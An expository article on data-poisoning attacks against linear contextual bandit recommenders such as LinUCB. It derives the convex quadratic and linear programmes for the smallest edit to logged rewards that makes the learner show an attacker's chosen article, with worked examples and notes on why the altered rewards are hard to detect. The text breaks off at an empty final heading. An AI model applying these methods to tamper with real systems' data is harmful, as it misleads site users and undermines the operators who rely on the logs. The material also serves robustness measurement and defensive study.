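# Convex programmes for finding the smallest data changes that mislead linear-reward learners

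## What does a linear-reward learner compute, and what can an attacker change?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data from which a machine-learning system learns. Researchers first studied it mainly in supervised learning, where a system such as a spam filter fits labelled examples, but systems that learn to choose actions from rewards are also vulnerable. A linear-reward learner is one such system. It models the expected reward of each action as a linear function of known features, then picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Finding the smallest change to its training data that makes it pick a different action chosen by the attacker is often a convex programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve to the true optimum. An attacker could use the answer to mislead the learner, and an engineer could use it to measure how much the data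 can be corrupted before the learner's choice changes.

### Contexts, arms and rewards

*Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) works out the basic attack, using a news website as the running example. The site has K articles and one prominent slot. It shows each visitor one article and logs 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Nobody finds out whether that visitor would have clicked on a different article. This is a contextual bandit problem. The context is a vector x of d numbers describing the visitor, the articles are the arms (named after the lever of a slot machine), and the learner observes a reward r only for the arm it picks.

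The linear model gives each arm a an unknown coefficient vector θ_a and assumes

r = xᵀθ_a + noise,

where xᵀθ_a multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds up the results. The vector x can be quite short. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, built such a learner, LinUCB, for the front page of Yahoo. They started from more than a thousand facts about each user (age band, region, browsing categories) and boiled them down to six numbers: degrees of membership in five clusters of like-minded readers, plus a constant 1. On a log of over 33 million events LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the context. Many people share the same six numbers, so an attack on "one context" can reach a good many readers.

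To estimate θ_a, the learner collects every past round in which it picked arm a. The contexts of those rounds form the rows of a matrix X_a, and the rewards form a vector y_a. Ridge regression then finds the θ that minimises ‖y_a − X_aθ‖² + λ‖θ‖², the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large coefficients. The answer has a closed form:

θ̂_a = V_a⁻¹X_aᵀy_a, with V_a = X_aᵀX_a + λI.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the penalty λ > 0 ensures that V_a is invertible even for an article that few visitors have seen. Li and colleagues set λ to 1. Everything in front of y_a depends only on the contexts, so the estimate is a weighted sum of the recorded rewards, with weights that do not depend on those rewards. Doubling a change to a reward therefore doubles the resulting change in the estimate.

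A learner that always picked the highest estimate could get stuck, because an article with an unlucky start would never get a second chance. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms add an exploration bonus that is large where the data are thin. In context x they pick the arm with the largest value of

xᵀθ̂_a + α_a‖x‖_{V_a⁻¹}, where ‖x‖_{V_a⁻¹} = √(xᵀV_a⁻¹x).

For example, suppose there is a single feature, always equal to 1, and λ = 1. The site has shown article A 4 times and got 2 clicks, so V_A = 5 and the estimate is 2/5 = 0.4. It has shown article B 24 times and got 10 clicks, so V_B = 25 and the estimate is again 0.4. The bonus is α/√5 ≈ 0.45α for A and α/5 = 0.2α for B, so with equal α the learner shows A, about which it has less data. Erasing one click from the record would lower the estimate by 0.2 if the click was on A or by 0.04 if it was on B, without changing either bonus.

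The factor α_a sets how generous the bonus is, and algorithms differ on it. LinUCB uses α = 1 + √(½ ln(2/δ)) for every arm, where δ is the accepted chance that the true expected reward lies outside the interval; δ = 0.05 gives about 2.36. Li and colleagues derive this value on the condition that the rewards are independent given the contexts, and they add that it may be too large in practice, so they tune α on a day of data. The condition is a real problem, since a bandit's later choices depend on its earlier rewards. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, list Li and colleagues among several authors who overlooked this, and they prove a bound that survives the dependence. Their algorithm, OFUL (for "optimism in the face of uncertainty, linear"), leads to

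α_a = σ√(2 ln(det(V_a)^{1/2} det(λI)^{−1/2} / δ)) + √λ·S,

where σ bounds the spread of the noise and S bounds the length of θ_a. This α_a differs between arms and grows slowly as data accumulate. In the toy case, with σ = ½ and S = 1, it comes to about 2.38 for A and 2.52 for B. For an attacker the difference between the two rules hardly matters, because neither formula contains a reward. Someone who can edit only rewards can move the estimates and has no grip on the bonuses.

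### Why the data sit still long enough to alter

In theory, the learner refits after every reward, but according to Ma and colleagues, updates in practice often come in batches, several times an hour or at night when fewer people visit. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Shroff (2019) describe this as a data buffer that collects choices and rewards for T rounds. The learner then refits on all the stored data, and its policy does not change between refits.

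One reason to update only occasionally is to save computation. LinUCB requires the inverse of a matrix for each arm, and Li and colleagues suggest storing the inverses and refreshing them periodically. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe a variant of OFUL that recomputes its estimate only when det(V), a measure of how much information has come in, has grown by a constant factor, which happens on the order of log n times over n rounds. The guarantee on regret (the reward lost by comparison with always choosing the best action) stays essentially the same, and in their experiment the variant needed about 350 times less computation.

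In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) report that in most applications the reward arrives seconds to days after the decision, often through a separate data path, and the system has to join the two records. They describe the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that ran on the MSN news site among others. It holds every record for the same delay before passing it to the learner. If the learner trained on quick rewards as soon as they arrived, it would for a while favour articles that draw quick clicks, especially clickbait.

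Ma and colleagues cite the Decision Service in support of batch updating, and it fits only loosely. Its learner takes in new data continuously, because breaking news can swing readers' interests within a day. Still, there is an interval in which a reward is already on record and has not yet affected the model. An offline attack alters it there. (An online attack changes rewards one at a time as the learner runs, and different limits apply to it.)

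### What the attacker knows and may touch

In the nightly version, the attacker gets into the site's backend after the day's clicks are in and before the refit. They have chosen a target context x* and a target arm a*. For example, they might want to show a particular article (a*) to readers of a certain political leaning (x*). They add a vector Δ_a to each arm's stored rewards y_a, and these vectors together form the perturbation Δ. They don't change the contexts, the record of which arm the learner picked or the algorithm itself. The attacker knows the algorithm and has the whole history. They want a* to have the highest upper confidence bound at x* with the smallest sum of squared changes, which Ma and colleagues use as a stand-in for the risk of detection.

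Full knowledge is a lot to assume of an attacker. In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) call even knowledge of the learning algorithm "a strong assumption", though they defend it as a starting point. Full knowledge is more plausible than it sounds for some linear systems. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016) point out that someone who sees enough successive forecasts from a linear forecasting model can, with a little extra information, work out the model exactly. A news site reveals less, since a visitor sees which article was chosen but none of the scores. Assuming full knowledge is still useful to a defender. A fully informed attacker finds the smallest perturbation that works, and its size is a lower bound on the change that a less informed attacker editing the same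 rewards would need.

The assumption that an attacker can edit the stored rewards of every arm is probably harder to justify. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) argues that getting a few examples into a training set is realistic, because so much training data comes from user actions, such as spam flags, or from text scraped off the web. It cites crude attacks of this kind on Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's chatbot Tay. But adding examples is different from editing stored rewards. Someone who sends fake visitors to a news site adds new rounds, including their contexts, for whichever articles the site shows them, but cannot change clicks already recorded. New rounds also change V_a, and with it the weights that made the estimate easy to predict.

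In other respects this attacker is weaker than a real intruder might be. Someone with access to the backend could also delete records or rewrite contexts. Ma and colleagues leave these options out for ease of exposition, and note that including them could make the optimisation combinatorial. They also let rewards take any real value, which is mathematically convenient but less realistic for a click log, where a reward of 0.37 would stand out.

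### Convex, quadratic and linear programmes

An optimisation problem, or programme, has a function to minimise and a set of permitted points. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The reward values from 0 to 1 form a convex set, but the pair {0, 1} does not, because the midpoint ½ is missing. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl-shaped curve. A convex programme minimises a convex function over a convex set.

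In a convex programme, every local optimum is also a global one. Suppose f is the function being minimised, and z is a permitted point where f is at least as low as at every nearby permitted point. Suppose also that some other permitted point w is better, so that f(w) < f(z). The point a small fraction t of the way from z to w is permitted because the set is convex. Because f is convex, its value there is at most (1 − t)f(z) + t·f(w), which is less than f(z). For small enough t this point is close to z, which contradicts the assumption that no nearby permitted point has a lower value. So no such w exists, and a solver that keeps reducing f cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. Without convexity, an attacker may find a perturbation that works but not know whether one half the size would have worked too, and a defender who uses the same search to measure robustness may overestimate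 it.

Two kinds of convex programme come up often, both with linear constraints, which require weighted sums of the unknowns to stay above or below given numbers. A linear programme minimises a linear function, while a quadratic programme, as the term is used here, minimises a convex quadratic function, such as a sum of squares.

Mei and Zhu give an example that can be a quadratic or a linear programme, depending on how the size of the changes is measured. Their data are the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000, and an ordinary least-squares line through the 101 points slopes down by 0.1 days a year. A fictitious attacker wants to hide the warming by editing the day counts until the slope is no longer negative. The slope is a weighted sum of the counts, so this requirement is one linear constraint. If the attacker minimises the sum of squared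 changes, the problem is a quadratic programme, and the solution adjusts counts across the whole record. If they minimise the sum of absolute changes, a standard rewriting with one extra variable per year makes it a linear programme, and the solution changes only the last point, by a large amount. Both attacks flatten the line, but an analyst would have to look for quite different signs of tampering in each case.

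### From teaching to attacking

The idea of computing an optimal training set predates its use in attacks. In *Machine Teaching*, Zhu (2015) poses the problem of finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. He hoped it would be used in education, where knowing how a student learns would let a teacher design the ideal lesson. Learning maps data to a model, and teaching inverts that map. Since many data sets lead to the same model, the teacher can choose among them. Mei and Zhu observe that the attacker's problem is almost the same as the teacher's, with the victim in place of the student.

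In the general form, the attacker starts from data D₀ and chooses new data D to minimise the sum of a risk (how far the resulting model is from the one they want) and an effort (how far D is from D₀). The model must minimise the learner's own objective on D, so the attacker can change it only through the data. This is a bilevel programme, an optimisation problem with another one inside its constraints. The attacker optimises over data on the upper level, and the learner optimises over parameters on the lower one. Bilevel programmes are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every instance in reasonable time. For learners with a convex and well-behaved objective, Mei and Zhu replace the lower level with its Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that hold at the learner's optimum, and then improve the data by gradient steps. In one test they altered the features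 of 4,601 emails until a logistic-regression spam filter gave no weight to the word "credit". This required an effort of 232 by their measure, against 390 for the obvious approach of setting that feature to zero in every email.

The forecasting attack of Alfeld and colleagues belongs to the same line of work but has no lower level, because the forecaster's model is fixed and the attacker changes only the recent values that go into it. If the model predicts each day as 0.5 times the previous day minus 0.6 times the day before that, a Monday of 1 and a Tuesday of 2 give 0.4 for Wednesday. The forecasts for Wednesday and later days change linearly with the Monday and Tuesday values. The attack is therefore an ordinary quadratic programme if the attacker minimises the squared distance to a preferred forecast under linear limits on the changes, such as those on a botnet that can add up to β fake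 page visits a day and remove none.

The bandit attack is a two-level problem because the learner refits on the data the attacker has altered. The optimality condition of ridge regression gives a closed formula for θ̂_a, which is linear in the rewards. Replacing the lower level with V_a⁻¹X_aᵀ(y_a + Δ_a) removes the inner optimisation and leaves the perturbation Δ as the only unknown.

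## How does the search for the smallest reward change become a convex programme?

On the news site, the attacker's search and the learner's refit form two nested optimisation problems:

minimise Σ_a ‖Δ_a‖² over the perturbation Δ,

subject to a* having the highest upper confidence bound at x*,

where, for each arm a, θ̂_a minimises ‖(y_a + Δ_a) − X_aθ‖² + λ‖θ‖² over θ.

Mei and Zhu's general objective is the sum of a risk and an effort. Here the risk is zero if the learner picks a* and infinite if it doesn't, so the problem is to minimise the effort subject to the constraint that the learner picks a*. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) describes training-set poisoning in general as a search for a small change to the data that makes the trained model meet a stated condition. It rates such attacks as harder to compute than test-time attacks, which alter a single input to a finished model,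 because a change to the training data affects the model only through the learning algorithm, but for ridge regression a little calculus removes this difficulty.

### Removing the inner problem

The function that the learner minimises is bowl-shaped and has a single lowest point, where its gradient is zero. Setting the gradient to zero gives

X_aᵀ(X_aθ − y_a − Δ_a) + λθ = 0, or equivalently V_aθ = X_aᵀ(y_a + Δ_a).

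Multiplying both sides by V_a⁻¹ gives the usual closed formula for θ̂_a, with y_a + Δ_a in place of y_a. The learner's problem is unconstrained, so this equation is its only Karush-Kuhn-Tucker condition, and a vector θ satisfies it exactly when θ is the learner's fit. Replacing the inner problem with the formula therefore changes neither the reward changes available to the attacker nor their sizes.

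A problem with one level is not necessarily convex. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the same substitution works for certain convex learners, but describes computing an optimal training set as an open problem in general, and especially hard when the learner has no closed-form solution. The bandit case is easier because this attacker does not change the contexts, so nothing in the equation multiplies Δ_a by another unknown.

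### The influence vector

After the attack, the learner's predicted reward for arm a in the target context is

x*ᵀθ̂_a = x*ᵀV_a⁻¹X_aᵀy_a + x*ᵀV_a⁻¹X_aᵀΔ_a.

The first term is the prediction from the genuine log. The second is the attacker's contribution, which is easier to read with the shorthand

p_a = X_aV_a⁻¹x*.

The influence vector p_a of arm a has one entry for each round in which the learner picked that arm. The entry for round i, with context x_i, is x_iᵀV_a⁻¹x*, the amount by which the prediction rises when that round's reward rises by 1. The attacker's contribution to the prediction is p_aᵀΔ_a, the sum of the reward changes weighted by these entries.

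In the earlier two-article example, every entry of the influence vector is 0.2 for article A and 0.04 for article B. With more features, the entries differ from one record to the next. Suppose an article has three records, with contexts (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and λ = 1. Then V has 3s on the diagonal and 1s off it. For the target context (1, 0), the influence vector is (3/8, −1/8, 2/8).

The second record has a negative entry, even though it shares no features with the target context, because the third record links the two features. A higher reward at (0, 1) makes the regression attribute more of the reward at (1, 1) to the second feature and less to the first. An attacker who wanted to raise the prediction at (1, 0) would therefore lower the second reward.

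The exploration bonus α_a‖x*‖_{V_a⁻¹} does not depend on the rewards in LinUCB or OFUL, so it is a constant in this attacker's problem. Ma and colleagues allow α_a to depend on "observed data", which taken literally would include the rewards. Their formulation needs a narrower reading that excludes them, because a bonus based on the spread of the recorded rewards would change with Δ.

### One half-space for each rival

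Let u_a be the upper confidence bound of arm a at x* before the attack. Since the bonus stays put, the bound after the attack is

u_a + p_aᵀΔ_a.

The target arm beats arm a by at least ε if u_{a*} + p_{a*}ᵀΔ_{a*} is at least ε + u_a + p_aᵀΔ_a. Moving the unknowns to the left gives

p_{a*}ᵀΔ_{a*} − p_aᵀΔ_a ≥ ε + u_a − u_{a*}.

The left side is how much the target gains relative to arm a, and the right side is how much it must gain, which is its original deficit plus the margin. The attacker can raise the target's rewards where their influence is positive, lower arm a's, or do both.

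Δ can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for every recorded reward and the genuine log at the origin. The inequality restricts Δ to one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. Each of the K − 1 rival arms contributes one half-space, and a successful perturbation must lie in all of them. Half-spaces are convex, and *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, lists intersection among the operations that preserve convexity. The intersection of finitely many half-spaces is a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces that may extend to infinity. The attacker wants the point of this polyhedron nearest to the origin.

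The two-article example has 28 recorded rewards and so 28 axes. With LinUCB's α of about 2.36, the upper confidence bounds are 1.455 for A and 0.872 for B. If the attacker wants B, the only condition is

0.04 × (total change to B's rewards) − 0.2 × (total change to A's rewards) ≥ ε + 0.583.

### Weak attacks, strong attacks and the margin

The margin ε might look like an optional extra, since the learner picks a* as soon as its upper confidence bound is highest by any amount at all. Ma and colleagues call this bare win a weak attack. It replaces the inequality above with a strict one:

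p_{a*}ᵀΔ_{a*} − p_aᵀΔ_a > u_a − u_{a*}.

They remark that these constraints "do not result in a closed convex set". The set is convex but not closed, because a closed set includes its boundary and a strict inequality leaves the boundary out.

If a* loses on the genuine data, there is no smallest weak attack. Any perturbation that makes a* win strictly leaves a little slack in every inequality, so the attacker can shrink all the changes by some tiny fraction and still succeed. The same argument applies to the shrunken perturbation, so the sizes of successful perturbations approach a lower limit that none of them reaches.

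Ma and colleagues call an attack ε-strong if it makes a* lead every rival by at least some fixed ε > 0. The set of perturbations that meet this requirement is closed, so it contains a smallest one whenever any perturbation works, and a* wins outright at every point in the set. Allowing equality without a margin would also close the set, but it would include ties, which the rule "pick the highest" does not settle. Liu and Shroff use the same device, with a margin written ξ, for bandits that have no contexts and rank arms by their average reward.

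Ma and colleagues set the margin ε to 0.001 in their experiments. In one simulated trial, five arms started with upper confidence bounds of 0.204, 0.097, 0.959, 0.507 and 0.818, and the attacker wanted the learner to choose arm 2, which had the lowest bound. After the attack, the bounds were 0.204, 0.605, 0.604, 0.507 and 0.604. Arm 2 then led arms 3 and 5 by only ε. The attack left arms 1 and 4 unchanged because arm 2's new bound already exceeded theirs by more than ε.

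Requiring a margin makes the smallest perturbation larger, but usually only slightly. With a single rival, the perturbation's Euclidean size is proportional to the gain the target needs, because scaling every change scales the gain by the same factor. In the two-article example, a margin of 0.001 on top of a deficit of 0.583 adds about 0.2% to the size, and a margin of 0.1 would add 17%. With several rivals, the smallest deficit limits how much the margin can add. In the five-arm trial that deficit is 0.204 − 0.097 = 0.107. If a perturbation only produces a tie, making it 1% larger would give the target a lead of at least 0.00107 over every rival, so the margin of 0.001 added less than 1% to the size.

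A larger margin also makes some target contexts impossible to attack when data are scarce, but it offers some protection if the attacker's copy of the log is slightly wrong. The programme doesn't determine the right trade-off, so the attacker has to choose ε in advance. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) instead treats the margin as the unknown in linear Markov decision processes, where decisions follow one another and both rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Its convex programme returns the attackability gap ε*, the largest margin the target can have without any change to its own reward. If ε* is negative, no attack whose total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes can control the learner in nearly all of them, at least for the standard algorithm covered by the proof.

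### The full quadratic programme

With the margin in place, the attacker's problem is

minimise Σ_a ‖Δ_a‖²

subject to p_{a*}ᵀΔ_{a*} − p_aᵀΔ_a ≥ ε + u_a − u_{a*} for every a ≠ a*.

The function to minimise is a sum of squares and the constraints are linear, so the problem is a quadratic programme. The attacker computes the influence vectors and the original upper confidence bounds from the log, then passes the resulting numbers to a solver, which does not have to be designed for bandits or regression.

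If the programme has a solution, it has only one. If two different perturbations tied for smallest, the point halfway between them would also satisfy the convex constraints and would have a lower sum of squares, so neither could be the smallest. Two analysts who start from the same log, target and margin will therefore get the same perturbation, up to rounding.

The programme has one unknown for each logged reward and one condition for each rival arm. In a test on Yahoo's news data, Ma and colleagues used 8,000 visits and 20 articles, which gave 8,000 unknowns and 19 conditions. They also added limits to keep each altered reward between 0 and 1.

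### What counts as small

The learner's behaviour does not determine how to measure the size of the reward change, so the sum of squares is only one option. Ma and colleagues note that any norm works and that the choice depends on the application. A norm is a measure of a vector's length that scales with the vector and obeys the triangle inequality, and these two properties make it convex. Two other norms lead to linear programmes. The *Modeling Cookbook* from MOSEK (2025), a maker of optimisation software, gives the standard rewritings.

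To minimise the sum of absolute changes, the programme uses a variable z_i for each record, with the constraints −z_i ≤ Δ_i ≤ z_i, and minimises the sum of the z_i. At the optimum, each z_i equals |Δ_i|, since no other constraint involves it. To minimise the largest absolute change, the programme uses a single variable t, with −t ≤ Δ_i ≤ t for every record, and minimises t. Neither formulation changes the rival conditions.

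The choice makes a big difference to the answer. Here are the smallest perturbations that make the learner pick B in the two-article example, with ε = 0.001:

| Attacker minimises | Change to each of A's 4 rewards | Change to each of B's 24 rewards | Sum of absolute changes | Euclidean norm | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | −0.589 | +0.118 | 5.18 | 1.31 | 0.589 |
| Sum of absolute changes | −0.730 (if spread evenly) | 0 | 2.92 | 1.46 | 0.730 |
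| Largest change | −0.332 | +0.332 | 9.29 | 1.76 | 0.332 |

If the attacker minimises the sum of absolute changes, they change only A's rewards, because a unit of change to one of A's rewards has five times the effect of the same change to one of B's. If they minimise the largest change, they alter every record by the same amount, because changing the other records by that much doesn't increase the largest change. Minimising the sum of squares gives a result between these two, with larger changes to the records that have more influence.

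The right measure depends on what the size is supposed to represent. If the site flags any individual reward that looks odd, the largest change is probably the best measure. If each edit carries a risk regardless of its size, the attacker would rather minimise the number of altered records. But that count is not convex. A perturbation that alters only record 1 and another that alters only record 2 each have a count of one, but their midpoint alters both records and has a count of two. MOSEK describes the sum of absolute values as an overwhelmingly popular convex stand-in for the count, but minimising the sum does not always minimise the count. In the example, the total of 2.92 could fall on one of A's records or be spread over all four, and the linear programme's objective value would be the same.

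In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) study bandits that start from a historical log, and measure an attack's cost by the number of fake records added to that log. They consider this closer to the practical cost of attacks such as fake reviews. Each added record also raises the number of observations for its arm, which shrinks that arm's exploration bonus, and their attack uses this effect. The reward-editing programme cannot accommodate this measure of cost because it treats the bonuses as constants.

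When a defender uses the programme to measure robustness, the result depends on the norm. In the example, the same log has a robustness of 1.31, 2.92 or 0.332, so a comparison between two learners means little unless both figures use the same norm.

### Several target contexts

An attacker may want a* to win in more than one context, such as for three kinds of reader. Ma and colleagues point out that repeating the constraints for each context is enough. Each target context x*_j has its own influence vectors and upper confidence bounds, and contributes K − 1 half-spaces. The perturbation Δ is the same in all of them because there is only one log. With three contexts and 20 articles, the programme has 57 constraints and is still quadratic. The target arm can differ between contexts.

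Extra conditions can only remove points from the permitted set, so the smallest perturbation for three contexts is at least as large as the one for any of the three alone. The conditions may also conflict, so that no perturbation satisfies them all.

Ma and colleagues add that the situation is more complicated if the set of target contexts is infinite or very large. The problem is still convex, because each context restricts Δ to a half-space and the intersection of any number of convex sets, even infinitely many, is convex. But a solver cannot work through an infinite list of constraints, so we have to find a finite description of them or settle for a sample.

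### A test for convexity

The derivation used few facts about ridge regression, and it suggests a test for other learners and other kinds of tampering. The test is whether the scores that determine the learner's decision are affine functions (linear functions plus a constant) of what the attacker can change, with everything else held fixed. The bandit meets this condition because the score of arm a is u_a + p_aᵀΔ_a.

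If the scores are affine functions of the reward changes, the successful changes form a convex set. For any learner, the lists of K scores in which the target leads every other arm by at least ε form a convex set. Boyd and Vandenberghe state the general rule that the points which an affine function maps into a convex set also form a convex set. Minimising any norm of the change over the successful changes is therefore a convex programme.

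The test is sufficient but not strictly necessary, because the programme is also convex if the target's lead over each rival is a concave function of the changes, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. But for this to hold whichever arm the attacker chooses as the target, the lead of arm 1 over arm 2 and the lead of arm 2 over arm 1 must both be concave. Each lead is the negative of the other, so both are concave only if they are affine.

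Whether the search is a convex programme depends as much on what the attacker changes as on the learner. In a ridge regression on one record, with a single feature c, a reward of 1 and λ = 1, the estimated coefficient is c/(c² + 1) times the reward, which is linear in the reward but not in c. The coefficient is 0.4 at c = 0.5, 0.5 at c = 1 and 0.4 again at c = 2. If an attacker who could edit c needed the coefficient to stay below 0.45, both 0.5 and 2 would work but 1, which lies between them, would not, so the set of permitted values is not convex.

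*Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The attacker adds records and chooses their features. The learner's problem is still convex and unconstrained, so the authors can still replace it with the condition that its gradient is zero. But that condition now contains products of the regression weights and the poisoned records' features, which are both unknowns, so the resulting single-level problem is not convex.

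The attack must also be offline for the contexts and the matrices V_a to stay fixed. In the nightly version, the log already records which article each visitor saw, so altering a morning click does not affect the afternoon's records. If the learner refitted after every click, an altered reward at nine o'clock could change which articles it showed at ten, and therefore the contexts and rewards recorded for each arm. The matrices V_a would then depend on the perturbation, and the scores would no longer be affine in it.

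## What does the smallest change look like, and how is it computed?

The smallest perturbation is a list of numbers, one for each logged reward. With a single target context, the list has a simple structure, and for a small log a pocket calculator is enough to find it. Ma and colleagues stop at the quadratic programme and leave the rest to a solver, so the derivation below goes beyond their paper. It first finds the smallest change that shifts one arm's estimated reward by a given amount, then works out how far to shift each arm's estimate.

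### Moving one arm

Suppose the attacker wants to move the upper confidence bound of arm a by an amount s_a. The reward changes must satisfy p_aᵀΔ_a = s_a, and many different lists of changes do. The shortest one is proportional to the influence vector:

Δ_a = s_a p_a / ‖p_a‖².

Any other list that produces the same movement equals this one plus a remainder. The remainder has no effect on the upper confidence bound, so it is at right angles to p_a. By Pythagoras's theorem, it adds its squared length to the total, so the attacker does best without it.

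The squared length of the shortest change is s_a²/w_a, where w_a = ‖p_a‖², so an arm with a larger w_a can be moved with a smaller change. The earlier article with three records has the influence vector (3/8, −1/8, 2/8) in the context (1, 0), so its w_a is 14/64, or about 0.219. To raise its prediction in that context by 0.1, the attacker changes the three rewards by +0.171, −0.057 and +0.114.

The altered rewards also fit the learner's model well. Since p_a = X_aV_a⁻¹x*, they are y_a + X_av, where v is a multiple of V_a⁻¹x*. These are exactly the rewards the log would contain if the arm's true coefficient vector were θ_a + v and the noise were the same. With plenty of data, the learner's fit shifts to match, and the rewards scatter around the new predictions about as much as they did around the old ones, so an analyst looking for a poor fit would find very little.

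### One level for all the arms

The attacker now has to choose only K movements, one per arm, instead of n reward changes:

minimise Σ_a s_a²/w_a

subject to u_{a*} + s_{a*} ≥ ε + u_a + s_a for every a ≠ a*.

This assumes that every w_a is positive. If w_a is zero, no change to the rewards can move that arm in the target context.

Suppose the target arm ends up at a level c. Every rival must then end at c − ε or below. If a rival starts below that level, changing its rewards would be a waste. If it starts above, the attacker should bring it down to c − ε and no further. The total cost therefore depends on c alone:

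F(c) = (c − u_{a*})²/w_{a*} + Σ_{a≠a*} (u_a − c + ε)₊²/w_a,

where (z)₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A higher c makes it more expensive to raise the target but leaves less to do on the rivals. The cost is lowest where its derivative is zero, which gives the level rule:

(c − u_{a*})/w_{a*} = Σ_{a≠a*} (u_a − c + ε)₊/w_a.

As c increases, the left side goes up and the right side goes down or stays at zero, so only one value of c satisfies the rule. If the target already wins by ε, that value is u_{a*} and the attacker changes nothing.

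If the attacker knew which rivals to lower, c would be the weighted average of u_{a*} and those rivals' values of u_a + ε, with weight 1/w_a on each arm. To find them, the attacker sorts all the rivals by upper confidence bound. Starting with the highest, it computes the average, then keeps adding the next rival as long as that rival's u_a + ε is above the current average. Each addition raises the average, but never past the value just added, so no rival has to be removed later.

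The same small problem arises in drug trials. Halder, Mondal and Kumar (2025), in *Testing Against Tree Ordered Alternatives in One-way ANOVA*, estimate the average effects of a control and several treatments, assuming that no treatment has a lower average than the control. One step of their method finds the averages that satisfy this condition and minimise the weighted sum of squared differences from the observed averages. Reversing the signs makes the control the target arm, whose average must be above all the others.

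The level rule is also a case of the continuous quadratic knapsack problem, which asks for the smallest weighted sum of squares when the weighted total is fixed and each unknown has a cap. *Dynamic-Threshold Algorithms for the Continuous Quadratic Knapsack Problem* (Liu, Xie and Yang, 2026) shows that each unknown in the solution is the smaller of its cap and a common threshold. In the bandit problem, the threshold is c − ε, a rival's cap is its original upper confidence bound, the weights are 1/w_a and the target has no cap. Solving the problem by sorting takes time of order K log K for K arms. Faster methods exist, and Liu and colleagues tested theirs on up to ten million unknowns, but they are hardly necessary for a site with 20 articles. Bisection, which repeatedly tries a level, compares the two sides of the rule and halves the interval, would also work. The solver for large convex problems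 described in *GeNIOS* (2023) finds a similar threshold this way.

### A worked example

Suppose there is one feature, every context is 1, λ = 1, α = 1 for every arm and ε = 0.01. Arms 1 and 2 have 9 records each, so every entry of their influence vectors is 1/10. Arm 3, the target, has 4 records, so every entry of its influence vector is 1/5.

| Arm | Records | Sum of rewards | UCB before | w_a | UCB after | Change to each reward |
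|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.1 | 1.126 | 0.09 | 0.950 | −0.196 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 0.916 | 0.09 | 0.916 | 0 |
| 3 (target) | 4 | 1 | 0.647 | 0.16 | 0.960 | +0.391 |

Arm 1 has the highest upper confidence bound, so it comes first in the sorted list. With arm 1 as the only rival to lower,

c = (0.647/0.16 + 1.136/0.09) / (1/0.16 + 1/0.09) ≈ 0.960.

The next rival, arm 2, has u_a + ε = 0.926, which is below 0.960, so the search stops and arm 2's rewards stay unchanged. Arm 3 has to rise by 0.313 and arm 1 has to fall by 0.176. These values satisfy the level rule, since 0.313/0.16 and 0.176/0.09 are both about 1.956. Multiplying 1.956 by a record's influence gives the size of the change to its reward, which is 0.391 for each record of arm 3 and 0.196 for each record of arm 1. The norm of the perturbation is √(4 × 0.391² + 9 × 0.196²), or about 0.978.

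The change would be larger if the attacker only raised arm 3's rewards or only lowered its rivals'. Raising arm 3's rewards alone would give a norm of 1.22. Ma and colleagues use an attack of this kind to prove that a solution exists, and that proof doesn't need the smallest attack. Lowering the rivals' rewards alone would give a norm of 1.88, because the attacker would have to bring down arm 2's as well.

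If arm 2's rewards added up to 7 instead of 6, its upper confidence bound would be 1.016, which is above the level c = 0.960, so arm 2 would have to be included in the average. Including it raises c to 0.986. The attacker then changes each reward of arm 1 by −0.167, of arm 2 by −0.045 and of arm 3 by +0.423. The norm rises only slightly, to 0.993.

### Why some arms are harder to move

By definition, w_a = x*ᵀV_a⁻¹X_aᵀX_aV_a⁻¹x*. Since X_aᵀX_a = V_a − λI, this becomes

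w_a = x*ᵀV_a⁻¹x* − λ‖V_a⁻¹x*‖².

The first part, x*ᵀV_a⁻¹x*, is the square of the quantity that α_a multiplies in the exploration bonus. It is an upper limit on w_a, and it shrinks as the learner collects more data on arm a in contexts like x*. The more such data the learner has, the larger the change needed to shift its reward estimate for arm a at x*.

In the one-feature case, an arm with m records has w_a = m/(m + λ)². With λ = 1, the squared cost of moving the arm by 1 is 6.25 for 4 records, 11.1 for 9 and 102 for 100. The cost eventually grows in proportion to the number of records, and its square root, the norm, grows more slowly. (With hardly any records an arm can also be hard to move, because the ridge penalty holds the estimate near zero. If λ is 100, for instance, a single record has little effect on the estimate.)

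When only one rival has to be lowered, the target and the rival split the gap in proportion to their values of w_a. In the worked example, arm 3 has fewer than half as many records as arm 1 and covers 64% of the gap. This is a problem for a real learner, which tends to avoid arms that look bad. An unpopular article therefore has few records, which makes it one of the easier articles to promote.

A larger log protects the learner less than the growing norm of the smallest perturbation suggests, because the attacker has to edit more records but can change each one by about the same amount. If the log in the worked example were repeated 100 times, arm 3 would have 400 records and the others 900 each. The norm of the smallest perturbation would be about 10.7, 11 times as large as in the original example, but the norm of the unaltered rewards would also be 10 times as large. Each reward would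 change by +0.446 for arm 3 and −0.198 for arm 1, much as before. An attacker who spreads the change evenly has to shift every reward by about 0.4 to shift their average by 0.4, however many rewards there are.

### What the simulations found

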